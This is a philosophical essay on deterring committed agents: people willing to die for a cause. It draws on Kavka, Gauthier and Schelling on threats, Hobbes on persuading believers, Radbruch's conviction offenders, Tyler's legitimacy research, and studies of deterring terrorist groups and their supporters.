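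He draws two stranger conclusions from this. The first is that a rational and good person cannot form the intention to retaliate. She can vow to do it, but intending to do something involves seeing sufficient reason to do it, and she knows there will be conclusive reasons against retaliating. A vengeful person can form the intention. The second is that a good person might therefore have a duty to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education that would leave her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. She could also hand the decision to people who already want revenge, or to a machine.

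On this view, being a committed agent benefits those who make threats just as it benefits their targets. A government known to want revenge more than survival can make threats that a sensible government cannot. But Kavka says real cases will be few, because bluffing is usually promising.

David Gauthier argued in a 1984 paper that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) explains that, on his view, the intention is rational if having it serves the agent's ends. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon, 1996) attributes Gauthier's inference to a concern with integrity, because it seems odd that someone could become irrational just by doing what she had rationally planned, without changing in any way. Kroon answers that a person who condemns pointless massacres in every other context does not preserve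 her integrity by planning one.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sided with Kavka. He saw no inconsistency in approving the intention to retaliate and condemning the retaliation, because they are different actions: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He thought a person who forms the intention and stands ready to carry it out is a strange mixture of good and evil, and that nobody needs a single verdict on her except a God who has to send her to heaven or hell.

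Gauthier's position is most attractive when applied to promises. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) discusses a puzzle of Kavka's in which an eccentric scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. By morning the money is already in your account or it isn't, so drinking the toxin seems pointless. But if you know you won't drink it, you can't form the intention, and you get nothing. Gauthier thinks the rational person forms the intention and drinks the toxin.

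By then Gauthier had noticed that most threats differ from the toxin case. Someone who drinks the toxin is ill but rich, and still better off than if she had never intended to drink it, whereas someone who carries out a failed threat is usually worse off than if she had never made it. In his example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One proposes to stop contributing, since the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone if he has to. The other threatens to let it fall apart. If the first stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the second with no usable lane, when without the threat he would at least have had one. So Gauthier withdrew his earlier defence and concluded that carrying out a single threat of this kind is normally irrational.

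He made an exception for policies. If a firm has a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices, a particular act of retaliation can be rational even at a loss, provided the firm is still better off than if it had never had the policy. The governor passes this test with ten committed preachers, because he is still 500 ahead after subtracting his loss from each arrest. The test rules out an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would bring disaster on the threatener if it failed. No earlier gains could make up for that disaster, so a rational agent could not sincerely make the threat.

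This seems to me the right place to draw the line between punishing preachers and destroying a country, but it leaves rational states without a threat that might have saved them. Lewis thought real states did not need that threat. After a nuclear attack, a commander could not know that his country was finished, or that hitting the enemy's remaining weapons would be useless. He could therefore intend to launch only a counterattack that might do some good, and that prospect would be frightening enough. Lewis compared the philosophers' version, in which the commander knows that only vengeance is left, to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in exchange for yours. A Christian should reply that the Devil has no such power, and Lewis thought the idea of such a commander was equally bogus.

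### Refusing threats as a policy

The target of a threat can reason about policies too. Gauthier remarks that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resisting threats, though he does not develop the idea. Suppose racketeers demand 30 from a shopkeeper and threaten to start a fire that would cost her 100 to repair. Once a racketeer has made the demand, paying is cheaper. But if she is known to pay, every racketeer in the city will demand money from her. Most of them will leave her alone if she is known to refuse, since starting fires is risky and brings in no money. She loses less by refusing as long as fewer than three in ten threaten her anyway and carry out the threat.

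She hates fires as much as anyone, so the policy gives people with ordinary fears some of the protection that fanatics have. It is harder to extend to death threats. If one racketeer in ten starts a fire, she can see afterwards that the policy has still saved her money, but no savings would make up for being killed. By Gauthier's test for apocalyptic threats, the believer can sincerely adopt the policy even then because she values something more than her life, but someone who doesn't cannot.

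The policy also has to distinguish threats from warnings. In Schelling's distinction, someone making a threat says he will do something he would otherwise have no reason to do, while someone giving a warning says what he will have reason to do anyway, such as fight back when attacked. Refusing to give in discourages the racketeer, because he starts fires only to make people pay, but it doesn't discourage a neighbour who will defend his house against burglars whether or not they give in to threats.

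The main difficulty is that threateners can have policies too. The racketeers might resolve to burn down every shop that refuses, whatever the consequences for themselves. If the shopkeeper has resolved never to pay, they will burn down the shop. Schelling describes a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. When two people bargain face to face, the first to say the words wins, but when they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before receiving the other's, which makes agreement impossible.

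Suppose two states are in a dispute over fishing grounds, and each can sign a binding demand. If neither signs, they split the fish, which counts as 0 for both. If only one signs, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both sign, they go to war and each loses 90. Each state does better to sign only if it thinks the chance that the other will sign is below one in nine. If both sign with exactly that probability, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. They then go to war in one dispute out of 81, and each loses about 1.1 per dispute on average, whereas both would get 0 if binding demands did not exist.

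Now suppose one of the states is so committed that it would lose only 5 from war, less than from giving way. It signs every time, and an ordinary state that knows this gives in every time. A reputation for never yielding is most useful when only one side has it, because two such states always go to war, although both would have preferred to split the fish.

Committing early makes things worse, because the first side to commit wins and neither wants to wait to find out what the other has done. Schelling notes that being unable to receive messages can even help a side, since it then learns of the other's commitment too late to be stopped from making its own. One proposal for limiting the damage is to give an agent a surrogate goal, a harmless decoy for threats to target, and researchers have tried this with language models. Schelling suggests that someone facing a committed opponent help him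 find a reading of his commitment that leaves room for a concession. For example, a union that has vowed to win a certain wage might accept part of it in fringe benefits if nobody can say exactly what they are worth.

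## The view that such people must be persuaded

Hobbes relied heavily on the fear of death, but he also made one of the strongest arguments that it is not enough. He begins chapter 38 of *Leviathan* (1651) by observing that justice depends on the sovereign's power of life and death, so a state cannot survive if anyone else can give "greater rewards than life" or inflict "greater punishments than death". He considers eternal life a greater reward than the present one, and eternal torment a greater punishment than dying. He concludes that anyone who wants to avoid civil war has to find out what scripture means by eternal life and eternal torment, and which acts lead to each.

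Suppose a preacher tells a London apprentice in 1642 that God will damn anyone who sides with the king. The apprentice counts death as a loss of 100 and hell as a loss of 10,000, and he thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the preacher is right. He then expects to lose 500 on average by siding with the king, but only 100 if he refuses and is certain to hang. The king has no worse punishment than hanging, so he can deter the apprentice with the gallows only if the apprentice comes to think that the preacher's chance of being right is below one in a hundred.

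Threats will not change the beliefs of someone who values something more than his life. Hobbes says in chapter 32 of *Leviathan* that a sovereign can oblige a man not to declare his disbelief but cannot oblige him to believe, because people cannot change their beliefs at will. A king can make an apprentice who sides with the rebels keep quiet, but the apprentice will still join them when they reach his street.

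The king also needs people to carry out his punishments. Hobbes raised this problem in *Behemoth*, his history of the English civil war, in a passage that the philosopher Sharon Lloyd quotes in *Decriminalising Hobbes*, Marshall's interview with her. If people do not know their duty, an army might force them to obey the laws, but "what shall force the army?" The soldiers have listened to the same preachers as everyone else. At some point the people enforcing the laws must be acting because they think they should, and Hobbes says in the same book that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people".

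### The war behind the argument

Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* during a decade in which England fought a civil war, executed its king and abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords. *Behemoth*, published in 1679, covers the years from the 1630s to 1660 in a dialogue between speakers called A and B. The historian Paul Seaward describes it as a narrative borrowed largely from other publications and combined with the political views of *Leviathan*.

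Hobbes put much of the blame on preachers. As Lloyd summarises *Behemoth* for Marshall, ambitious sect leaders taught ordinary people false ideas about their religious duties and what salvation requires, and used these ideas to win their support for a rebellion. The preachers had learned their doctrines at the universities, which Hobbes compared to the Trojan horse.

Hobbes did not think the followers were foolish, given what they believed. In chapter 43 of *Leviathan*, he says that if obeying a command really would lead to damnation, "then it were madness to obey it". He thought their mistake was in their beliefs about what God wanted, so he looked for a remedy there.

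### A reading of scripture that permits obedience

Hobbes tried to show his Christian readers that they could obey their king without risking salvation. He argued that salvation requires only faith in Christ and obedience to laws. In his view, the only article of faith anyone must hold is that Jesus is the Christ, meaning the king whom God had promised to send. One of his arguments was that the thief crucified beside Jesus was saved after professing nothing more. Hobbes also held that God accepts a serious effort to obey in place of perfect success, and that God's laws include a command to obey the civil sovereign.

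Hobbes argues that a Christian king allows his subjects to believe that Jesus is the Christ, so they lose nothing essential by obeying him, even if he is wrong about other doctrines. Under a non-Christian king, faith is "internal and invisible", and subjects have the same licence as Naaman, a Syrian commander in the Bible. Naaman asked pardon for bowing in a pagan temple with his master, and the prophet Elisha sent him away in peace. Hobbes adds that an act done only in obedience to the law is the sovereign's, not the subject's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* suggests that this matters to his project because Christians could not reasonably be expected to obey if God would hold them responsible for what the sovereign made them do.

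This argument is aimed at people like the believer whose governor orders her to renounce her faith. If she came to agree with Hobbes that a forced renunciation is the governor's act, she could say the words without breaking her rule.

Hobbes also described a less terrible hell. In chapter 38 he says that the fire may be everlasting, but that he finds no text in which any individual lives in it for ever. On his reading, the damned suffer and then die a second time. Suppose this persuades the apprentice that damnation would be a loss of 200 instead of 10,000. Even if he still gives the preacher a one in twenty chance of being right, his expected loss from siding with the king is now only 10. A one in five chance of hanging, an expected loss of 20, is enough to deter him.

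Someone who thinks damnation is infinitely bad, or who puts avoiding it before everything else, will not be moved by a slightly smaller chance of it. Hobbes has an answer here too, because he holds that rebellion is itself a sin. He only has to make rebellion look like the greater risk to the soul, which he can do without proving the preacher wrong. If the apprentice thinks he has a 5 per cent chance of damnation if he obeys the king and 8 per cent if he rebels, he will obey without the king having to threaten him.

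### Schools, pulpits and censorship

Hobbes gives the sovereign control over what people are taught, because persuading one generation of adults would not be enough. Chapter 30 makes the sovereign responsible for appointing teachers and examining doctrines. The sovereign must also teach people the reasons for his powers, because those powers cannot be maintained by "any civil law or terror of legal punishment". People who do not know why they owe obedience see punishment as an act of hostility, and they will resist it once they think they are strong enough.

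Hobbes wanted to remove doctrines such as that private conscience decides what is lawful, that subjects may kill a tyrant, and that sovereign power can be divided. He proposed setting regular times for people to gather and learn their duties, as the Jews did on the Sabbath. He thought most people were too busy with work or pleasure to think hard about such questions and took their ideas from the pulpit. Because preachers learned their doctrines at the universities, he concluded that the people's instruction depended on teaching the universities properly. He imagined being asked whether he meant to teach the universities himself, and replied that anyone who saw what he was doing could easily tell what he thought.

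He rejected the objection that common people could not understand all this, saying that their minds are "like clean paper" unless powerful men or scholars have already scribbled on them. He thought the rich and the learned would be harder to teach, because the doctrine limits the power of the rich and exposes the errors of the learned.

### Did Hobbes think force was enough?

Lloyd (1992), in *Ideals as Interests in Hobbes's Leviathan*, treats this part of *Leviathan* as central to Hobbes's argument. She calls an interest that overrides the fear of death a *transcendent interest*, and claims that Hobbes never believed physical force alone could secure order. The examples she gave Marshall include martyrs and revolutionaries, but also people who volunteer for military service, parents protecting their children and proud people defending their reputations.

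Most earlier philosophers in the analytic tradition had read Hobbes as saying that credible threats of force could be enough to prevent rebellion. The best-known versions are David Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) and two books from 1986, Jean Hampton's *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* and Gregory Kavka's *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory*. Kavka claimed only that self-interest usually outweighs other motives, but all three books derive Hobbes's politics mainly from the choices of people who want to stay alive and live comfortably. In the state of nature, Hobbes's name for life without government, such people cannot trust one another. A sovereign makes it sensible for them to keep their agreements by punishing those who break them.

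This reading relies mostly on the first half of *Leviathan*. In chapter 13, Hobbes puts fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace, and in chapter 17 he says that covenants without the sword are only words. The hardest passage for Lloyd is in chapter 14, where Hobbes says that the passion to rely on is fear, either of invisible spirits or of other people. He says that the spirits have more power, but that people commonly fear each other more.

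Lloyd relies on the second half of *Leviathan*, which is about religion, and on *Behemoth*. The opening of chapter 38 and the remark in chapter 30 about the terror of legal punishment both support her. It is also hard to explain on the older reading why Hobbes would spend half of a long book interpreting the Bible if the threat of execution were enough to secure obedience. Some scholars think he wanted to show Christians that they could accept his politics, while others doubt that he was a sincere Christian and think he meant to undermine his readers' faith. If the second group is right, Hobbes was trying to get rid of the transcendent interest, whereas Lloyd thinks he was trying to reconcile it with obedience, but in both cases he was trying to change what people believed.

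Lloyd seems right that Hobbes thought force insufficient. In chapter 14 Hobbes describes only what people "commonly" fear, and a civil war does not need a majority. But it does not follow that he thought persuasion could replace force. In chapter 38 he still rests justice on the power of life and death, and he objects that someone else is promising or threatening more than the sovereign can. Once the apprentice stops believing the preacher, he fears the gallows again, and Hobbes wants the sovereign to keep that threat.

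Kavka, who used Hobbes to think about nuclear deterrence, liked to tell Lloyd that her reading of Hobbes was probably the historically accurate one, but that his own was more interesting because it applied better to current events. Lloyd points out to Marshall that Kavka said this before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Offenders who think they are right

Hobbes blamed the war partly on the doctrine that subjects sin if they obey a command they have not first judged lawful. Criminal courts also deal with people who believe this. The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch called such a person a *conviction offender* (*Überzeugungsverbrecher*), someone who breaks the law because he thinks his moral, religious or political beliefs oblige him to. Radbruch, a minister of justice in the early Weimar Republic, gave these offenders a separate penalty in his draft criminal code of 1922. They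 would be confined for as long as other offenders, but in a form of custody that carried no dishonour.

Radbruch thought that the state could fight a conviction offender as an opponent but had no right to try to reform him. An ordinary thief usually agrees that stealing is wrong, so the state can appeal to standards he already accepts. The conviction offender thinks his act was right, and Radbruch, who did not believe that anyone could prove ultimate values, denied that the state could claim to know better. He accepted that the state may imprison such people to protect itself. But only argument can change their minds, because imprisonment gives them no reason to think they were wrong.

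Trying to shame them is no better, because a revolutionary who despises the state's idea of honour has little reason to mind being dishonoured by it. German courts could also take away a criminal's civic rights, and de Groot's *Your Honor Is Not My Honor* describes how critics during and after the First World War increasingly came to see this as an uncivilised relic.

Radbruch's proposal reappeared in a 1925 draft but never became law. One difficulty was proof, because a court would have to decide whether a defendant had really acted from conviction, and a milder penalty gives every defendant a reason to claim so. The preachers' oath has the same problem, since it protects people only while few ordinary preachers swear it.

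### Why most people obey

If Hobbes is right that government rests on opinion, we would expect people who accept the government's authority to obey it even when punishment is unlikely. The American psychologist Tom Tyler tested this in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984, and 804 of them again about a year later. He asked how often they broke six everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering, shoplifting and drunk driving. He also asked how likely they thought they were to be caught, whether they thought these acts were wrong, and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and the courts. About four in five agreed that people should obey the law even when it goes against what they think is right.

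People who saw the authorities as legitimate, meaning entitled to obedience, broke these laws less often, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought punishment was. The perceived likelihood of punishment made little difference by itself. People's views of legitimacy depended more on whether the police and courts had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

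These findings support the argument about the army. If most people obey without being watched, the state needs force only for the few who do not. The findings give much weaker support to the claim that legitimacy can win over committed people, because they concern offences such as littering, which people do not sacrifice their lives to commit. Tyler also found that personal morality predicted obedience better than legitimacy did. That helps the government when citizens agree that shoplifting is wrong, but a conviction offender believes he ought to break the law.

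Later research has come closer to the hard cases. Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq (2010), in *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing*, surveyed 300 Muslim Americans in New York. Those who thought the police behaved fairly were more willing to help them prevent terrorism, for example by reporting suspicious activity. This is evidence about an attacker's neighbours rather than the attacker, but the neighbours can make an attack much less likely to succeed, so persuading them is a way to achieve deterrence by denial.

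Surveys like these cannot easily show that fair treatment causes obedience, because law-abiding people may simply have better experiences with the police. Nagin and Telep (2017) made this criticism in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, and found little convincing evidence that fairer treatment makes people more likely to obey the law. In a later randomised trial, reported in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd and colleagues (2022) compared 120 high-crime places in three American cities, where some of the officers had received intensive training in treating people fairly. Crime fell by 14 per cent in the places with trained officers, relative to those with ordinary policing. But residents' views of police legitimacy did not differ significantly between the two, so it is not clear that crime fell for the reason Tyler gives.

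### Persuasion takes too long

Education is too slow to stop someone who will plant a bomb tonight. Hobbes's programme would take a generation, because it has to pass from the universities to the preachers and then to their congregations. Hobbes replies that teaching people their duties is not difficult "whilst a sovereign has his power entire". That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't help a king who has already lost control of London. In *Behemoth*, one of Hobbes's speakers considers killing instead of persuasion. He asks whether it would have been better to kill the seditious ministers, who were perhaps a thousand, before they had preached. The speaker admits that this would have been a great massacre, but thinks the death of 100,000 people is a greater one.

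A better reply is that not everyone has to be persuaded. If Hobbes was right that the leaders of the sects were ambitious men, some of them may have wanted power more than salvation, and threats could have worked on them. The sincere believers were the followers, who had picked up their beliefs from sermons and might have picked up different beliefs if they had heard different sermons.

Changing a few minds can also make threats useful again. The governor with 100 preachers loses by threatening them when 30 are committed, and breaks even at 20. If he persuades 11 of the 30 that God does not require them to preach if it means going to prison, only 19 are still committed and the threat is worth making. But those 19 go to prison, which people who recommend persuasion over force usually hope to avoid.

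### Persuasion or indoctrination?

Hobbes's sovereign decides what the universities teach and which doctrines are forbidden. *The Moral & Political Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2010), an admiring review of Lloyd's work, calls this solution "clearly illiberal". It quotes Lloyd as saying Hobbes wants to bring his readers to a single comprehensive doctrine and then use the full force of the state to enforce it and pass it on.

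Lloyd also gave Marshall a more liberal account of Hobbes's method. Hobbes, she said, starts from what each person already believes and looks for a reason that person would accept as sufficient. Someone who opposes abortion because the Bible forbids killing the innocent will not be moved by an argument about women's equality. To persuade him, one would have to show that the Bible does not forbid all such killing, or does not count a fetus as a person. Similarly, Hobbes tells a man who fears for his soul that obedience is necessary for salvation, and tells a parent that it keeps children safe. They need not agree about religion, as long as each has a reason to let a public authority settle disputes. Lloyd's teacher John Rawls wondered whether this made Hobbes the first political liberal.

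Each account fits part of *Leviathan*. Hobbes addresses the biblical arguments to adults, who can check them against their own Bibles and reject them. The passage about clean paper concerns people who have not yet had a chance to form an opinion. He defends his method there by saying that whole nations have come to believe that one body can be in innumerable places at once, which is against reason, so they can surely learn a doctrine that agrees with reason. But this shows that the method works just as well for false doctrines as for true ones, so a government could also use it to teach people to obey a tyrant.

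A defender of persuasion could keep the arguments and give up the censorship. Preachers would then be free to answer back, and nothing would guarantee that the government won. But the censorship also has a drawback that Hobbes should have recognised. In chapter 12 he says that religious leaders lose their reputation when people catch them teaching beliefs that serve their own power or wealth. A sovereign who pays the universities to teach obedience is open to the same suspicion. Committed people are especially likely to notice, since they have the most reason to ask who is behind the teaching.

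### Commitments that leave no room for obedience

Hobbes could offer Christians a reading of the Bible that permitted obedience because he thought there was one to find. Lloyd recommends the same approach to modern religious violence, using sources the believers themselves accept, and mentions efforts to reform the curricula of some madrassas. But she admits to Marshall that nobody can know in advance whether the Qur'an can be read as Hobbes would want, and Hobbes himself never tried to read it that way. On her account, he would say that truths cannot conflict, so any true scripture must be compatible with the duty to obey. He defended Galileo the same way, arguing that if the earth moves, true religion cannot contradict it. This reply will satisfy only people who already accept a duty to obey, since a rebel can use the same principle to conclude that there isn't one.

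How much room there is for persuasion depends on the commitment. A nationalist who wants independence above all else will not be talked into wanting something else, but if he is wrong that bombs bring it closer, evidence could change his mind. The believer might change her mind about whether a forced oath counts as a renunciation. Someone whose rule is never to obey an occupying government has nothing to reinterpret, because the rule forbids obedience itself.

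Persuasion that fails to produce obedience may still prevent rebellion. Hobbes says that Christians who put themselves in danger for their faith under an unbelieving king should expect their reward in heaven and must not make war on him. He adds that anyone who is not glad of a just occasion for martyrdom does not have the faith he professes. A government that persuaded believers of this would still face disobedience, but they would go quietly to prison instead of taking up arms.

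Hobbes also describes a case in which nobody tried persuasion. Young women in a Greek city were hanging themselves, so threatening them with death would obviously have been useless. Someone guessed that they might still care about their honour and advised the magistrates to display the bodies naked. According to Hobbes, the suicides then stopped.

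## The view that one must threaten what they value

The second view of committed agents is that governments can usually do what the magistrates in Hobbes's story did, and that if a threat of death fails against a martyr, they should threaten something or someone else.

### A punishment worse than death

Beccaria wanted to replace execution with penal servitude for life, partly because many people face death calmly, whether out of fanaticism, vanity, or a wish to end their misery. He thought they would lose their fanaticism and vanity in chains, where their misery would only be starting. He also thought religion made the gallows less frightening, since a robber could hope to repent at the last moment and be happy for ever. The robber might accept one bad day in exchange for years of freedom, but he would not accept a lifetime of forced labour in front of his fellow citizens.

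Beccaria cared mainly about the effect on onlookers. A spectator adds up all the wretched days of a convict's life, while the convict thinks about the present and slowly gets used to it. Servitude therefore frightens onlookers more than it hurts the convict. One convict also remains an example for years, whereas each new execution requires another crime.

Beccaria's argument for prison over execution fits the would-be martyr, who would gain 40 from execution and lose 30 in an obscure prison, but it fits other committed people less well. If fanaticism fades after ten years in chains, that deters a fanatic only if he expects it to fade, and someone sure of his faith will expect to keep it. Beccaria also claimed that nobody who thought about it would trade his liberty for the greatest advantage a crime could bring, but the nationalist would, because the advantage would go to his country. Beccaria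 accepted that a nation in upheaval might have to execute a prisoner whose power and connections made him dangerous even in custody, which describes many captured rebel leaders.

### Threatening the cause

To deter nationalists, a government has to threaten their nation's independence. Whether governments can make such threats became an urgent question after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States declared in its National Security Strategy that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, reply to three arguments for that conclusion: that terrorists are irrational, that they value their aims above anything a state could threaten, and that they have no fixed address where a state could strike back.

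They say that terrorist groups are rational in that they rank their goals and choose methods that serve them, even if some individual members do not. Groups took up suicide attacks, for example, because such attacks had won concessions from democracies. Al-Qaida was willing to work with Iraq's Baathists despite their opposing beliefs. Deterrence requires only that expected losses and gains influence a group's decision enough, not that the group calculate them perfectly.

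Trager and Zagorcheva think motivation is the most serious difficulty. They sort groups by how far they value their political goals above life, liberty and property, and by whether the state making the threat could accept any of those goals. If motivation is low, ordinary threats of prison or death can work. A highly motivated group will ignore those threats, but if the state could accept part of what the group wants, it can threaten to put that part out of reach. Only a highly motivated group whose goals are exactly opposed to the state's is beyond deterrence. They think the United States faces few such groups apart from parts of al-Qaida.

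Most of the 42 groups then on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations cared mainly about a local conflict in which the United States had little at stake. Suppose the nationalist belongs to such a group, and a foreign network offers it money and training in return for shelter. Accepting would raise the chance of independence from 0.10 to 0.12, but if a distant great power responded by arming his government, the chance would fall to 0.08. He refuses the offer if he thinks the great power is more likely than not to respond. This threat is more effective because he is devoted to the cause, even though that devotion makes threats to his life useless.

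The great power can send weapons to the government he is fighting, help his rivals, or stop his group from raising money abroad, all without knowing where he lives. Trager and Zagorcheva add that police and armies do find members of such groups when governments make it a priority.

Trager and Zagorcheva also want the assurance that accompanies a threat to be one the state can withdraw. Releasing captured militants gives a state no further hold over their group, whereas a state that stays out of a local war can join it later. A state can also offer to tolerate some violence. In 1996 Israel bombarded Lebanon to break the armed movement Hezbollah, and some 400,000 people fled north, but rockets kept landing in Israel. Hezbollah then agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its Lebanese allies agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah went on fighting Israeli troops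 in southern Lebanon. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally held, but Israel and Hezbollah went to war again in July 2006, a few months after the paper came out.

A state that faces many groups cannot credibly threaten to fight them all. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that it promise to concentrate on whichever proves most dangerous. If there are two groups, each then has a reason to be slightly less violent than the other. Since neither knows what the other will do, both have to hold back a good deal.

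### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front and Abu Sayyaf

Their main evidence comes from the southern Philippines, where the Moro Islamic Liberation Front was fighting for greater autonomy for the Muslim Moro people. The Front fought on after the Philippine army overran its main base in 2000, which suggests that it was highly motivated. It had opened training camps to al-Qaida and to Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian Islamist group. But its aims were local. It rejected the Taliban's call for a holy war against the United States, and the Philippine government seemed willing to grant some of what it wanted.

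After 2001 the American and Philippine governments threatened to have the Front added to the American terrorist list. The American ambassador also warned that the Front's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links with Jemaah Islamiah. In November 2002 the Front promised to help arrest about 100 suspected al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah operatives. It later gave intelligence to the Philippine army, including some about its own former members, and helped in operations against two kidnapping groups.

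Between January and July 2002, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops took part in an operation to destroy Abu Sayyaf and free three hostages. They killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived. The troops rescued one hostage, and the other two died. Abu Sayyaf moved from Basilan Island to Jolo Island and carried out more bombings, one of which killed an American soldier.

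Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that the threat to the Front achieved more than the attack on Abu Sayyaf. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, by their own account, Abu Sayyaf was mainly interested in ransom money, so the two groups differed in more than how they were treated. The Front may also have had other reasons to cooperate, since peace talks had begun before 2001. The warning about aid came in October 2003, eleven months after the Front's promise, so Washington evidently did not think the links had ended. Still, the Front, which had kept fighting after losing its main base, did help its enemies against other militants when its political prospects were at stake.

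### Threatening the people around the attacker

A large attack needs many people besides the attackers, and most of them want to live. *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), a RAND study for the American military's research agency, says that one should ask who might be influenced, to do or not do what, and in which circumstances, and that it is a mistake to ask whether al-Qaida can be deterred. The rich men who paid for Osama bin Laden's activities had families, fortunes and reputations to lose, though he may have had nothing to lose himself.

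Davis and Jenkins actually reject deterrence as "too limiting and too naive" and prefer to speak of influence, which includes inducements. But many of their suggestions are threats:

| Part of the organisation | What it values | What a government might do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Power, the cause, family | Turn them against each other, or convince them that attacks hurt the cause |
| Attackers | The cause, excitement, family | Make missions more likely to fail |
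| Financiers | The cause, wealth, power, life | Threaten ruin, prison and dishonour |
| Supporting states | Power, their own political goals | Threaten sanctions or military strikes |
| Religious leaders | Power, status, family | Discredit them, cut off their funds or threaten prison |
| Supporting population | Survival, the cause | Offer aid and a peace process, and encourage debate |

Wilner (2008) similarly argues in *Global Counterterrorism* that terrorist groups have to recruit, train, arm and pay their followers, and that they depend on outsiders for money and diplomatic support. Each of these needs gives a state a way to hurt the group.

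Davis and Jenkins warn that finding such opportunities is easier than acting on them. Many of the people a government would like to threaten live in other countries, whose governments would have to act. After Palestinian militants hijacked the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985, Italy released the leader of the group responsible because, according to Trager and Zagorcheva, the United States would not accept the diplomatic consequences of preventing the release. They argue that deterrence gives governments more reason to accept such consequences. Punishing one financier may do little by itself, but it can frighten others who are thinking of giving money.

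The attackers themselves may be easier to deter early. On the morning of an attack, the rebel whose cause is worth 300 to her may think it has a 0.8 chance of success. The temptation is then 240, and even certain death won't stop her. A year earlier, when she had no money or recruits, she might have put the chance at 0.1. The temptation would then have been only 30, so a penalty she counted as a loss of 60 would have deterred her if she thought she was more likely than not to suffer it. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore want states to punish the first steps towards an attack, although these are often the hardest to detect.

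Those who shelter attackers can be easier to find than the attackers. In 1998 Turkey massed troops on the Syrian border and threatened to invade because Syria was sheltering the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which was attacking Turkey. Syria expelled the party's leader, Abdullah Öcalan.

Davis and Jenkins would go further and have the United States threaten any state that even tolerates terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction, acting on weaker evidence than it would normally require. This could backfire, because a great power that acts on weaker evidence will punish some innocent states, and a government that expects to be blamed anyway has less reason to arrest terrorists.

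### The approval of supporters

Davis and Jenkins suggest that a would-be martyr's willingness to kill civilians rests on four beliefs: that the act is right, that the future is intolerable unless somebody acts, that heaven will reward him, and that his family will benefit or at least not suffer too much. A government could try to argue him out of these beliefs, as Hobbes would. It could also leave his beliefs alone and try to influence the people whose support his cause needs. If he expects them to condemn the attack, he has a reason to hold back for the sake of the cause, like the rebel who feared that her supporters would leave in disgust.

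Al-Qaida's leaders worried about losing Muslim supporters. In 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then its second in command, rebuked Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led its branch in Iraq, for brutality that was alienating Muslims. Two years later Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, whose writings had influenced early al-Qaida, argued publicly against killing non-Muslims in Muslim countries, and Zawahiri wrote a treatise in reply. But a group can worry about losing supporters without being deterred. Some months after the rebuke, Zarqawi's group bombed hotels in Amman and killed about 60 people, most of them Muslims. Even people in his home town then called for his death.

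Supporters may also fear for themselves. Davis and Jenkins propose publicising that smallpox released in the United States would soon reach the Middle East through international travel and kill huge numbers of people there. In Schelling's terms this is a warning rather than a threat, because the disease would spread whatever the United States did, so it can work even if nobody believes in American resolve.

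### When the state will oppose the cause anyway

Threatening a cause gives its followers no reason to hold back if the state is already doing all it can to defeat that cause. Davis and Jenkins see this problem in American policy. The United States is trying to eradicate terrorist organisations, the organisations know it, and it is unclear what either side could offer the other.

Suppose the great power will arm the nationalist's government whether or not his group shelters the foreign network. If the group refuses the network's offer, the chance of independence falls to 0.06. If it accepts, the chance is 0.08, so it accepts, and the great power has driven two enemies together. Trager and Zagorcheva think something like this may have happened in Egypt, where the government's success against the militant group Islamic Jihad may have led Zawahiri, its founder, to join forces with bin Laden.

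They argue that a state should limit its demands and make threats only where it can accept some of what the group wants. The United States cared little about Moro autonomy, so it could offer to leave the Moro Front alone. A government fighting for its own territory finds this harder, but it can still promise to fight less hard, or to keep talking about autonomy, as long as the group refrains from certain acts. The group has to believe the promise, though, and the Front had already seen several ceasefires give way to more fighting.

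A group may also hold off attacking only while it prepares a worse attack. Trager and Zagorcheva call this temporary deterrence, and think it may partly explain why terrorist attacks became fewer but deadlier in the 1990s. The pause gives a state time to find the group, but is harmful if the state mistakes it for peace.

### Punishing relatives

Some attackers who do not fear death would hate to see their families suffer. Trager and Zagorcheva mention threats to families and communities only in a footnote, where they say that such threats could well rally support for the terrorists. Davis and Jenkins doubt that threatening families is as simple or as moral as its advocates suppose.

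The moral objection applies even if the threat works. Suppose a state imprisons an attacker's sister who knew nothing about his plans. She has done nothing wrong and could not have avoided prison by obeying the law. The state makes her suffer to influence other people. Someone who shares Starkie's view about convicting the innocent will reject this however many lives it saves.

Someone who judges punishments by their results might accept punishing an attacker's relatives, but would have to count all the results. If soldiers knock down a young man's house because of what his cousin did, other young men learn that staying out of trouble does not protect them, so they have less to lose by taking part in attacks. Israel has demolished the homes of attackers' families, and whether this reduces attacks is a separate question from whether it is fair.

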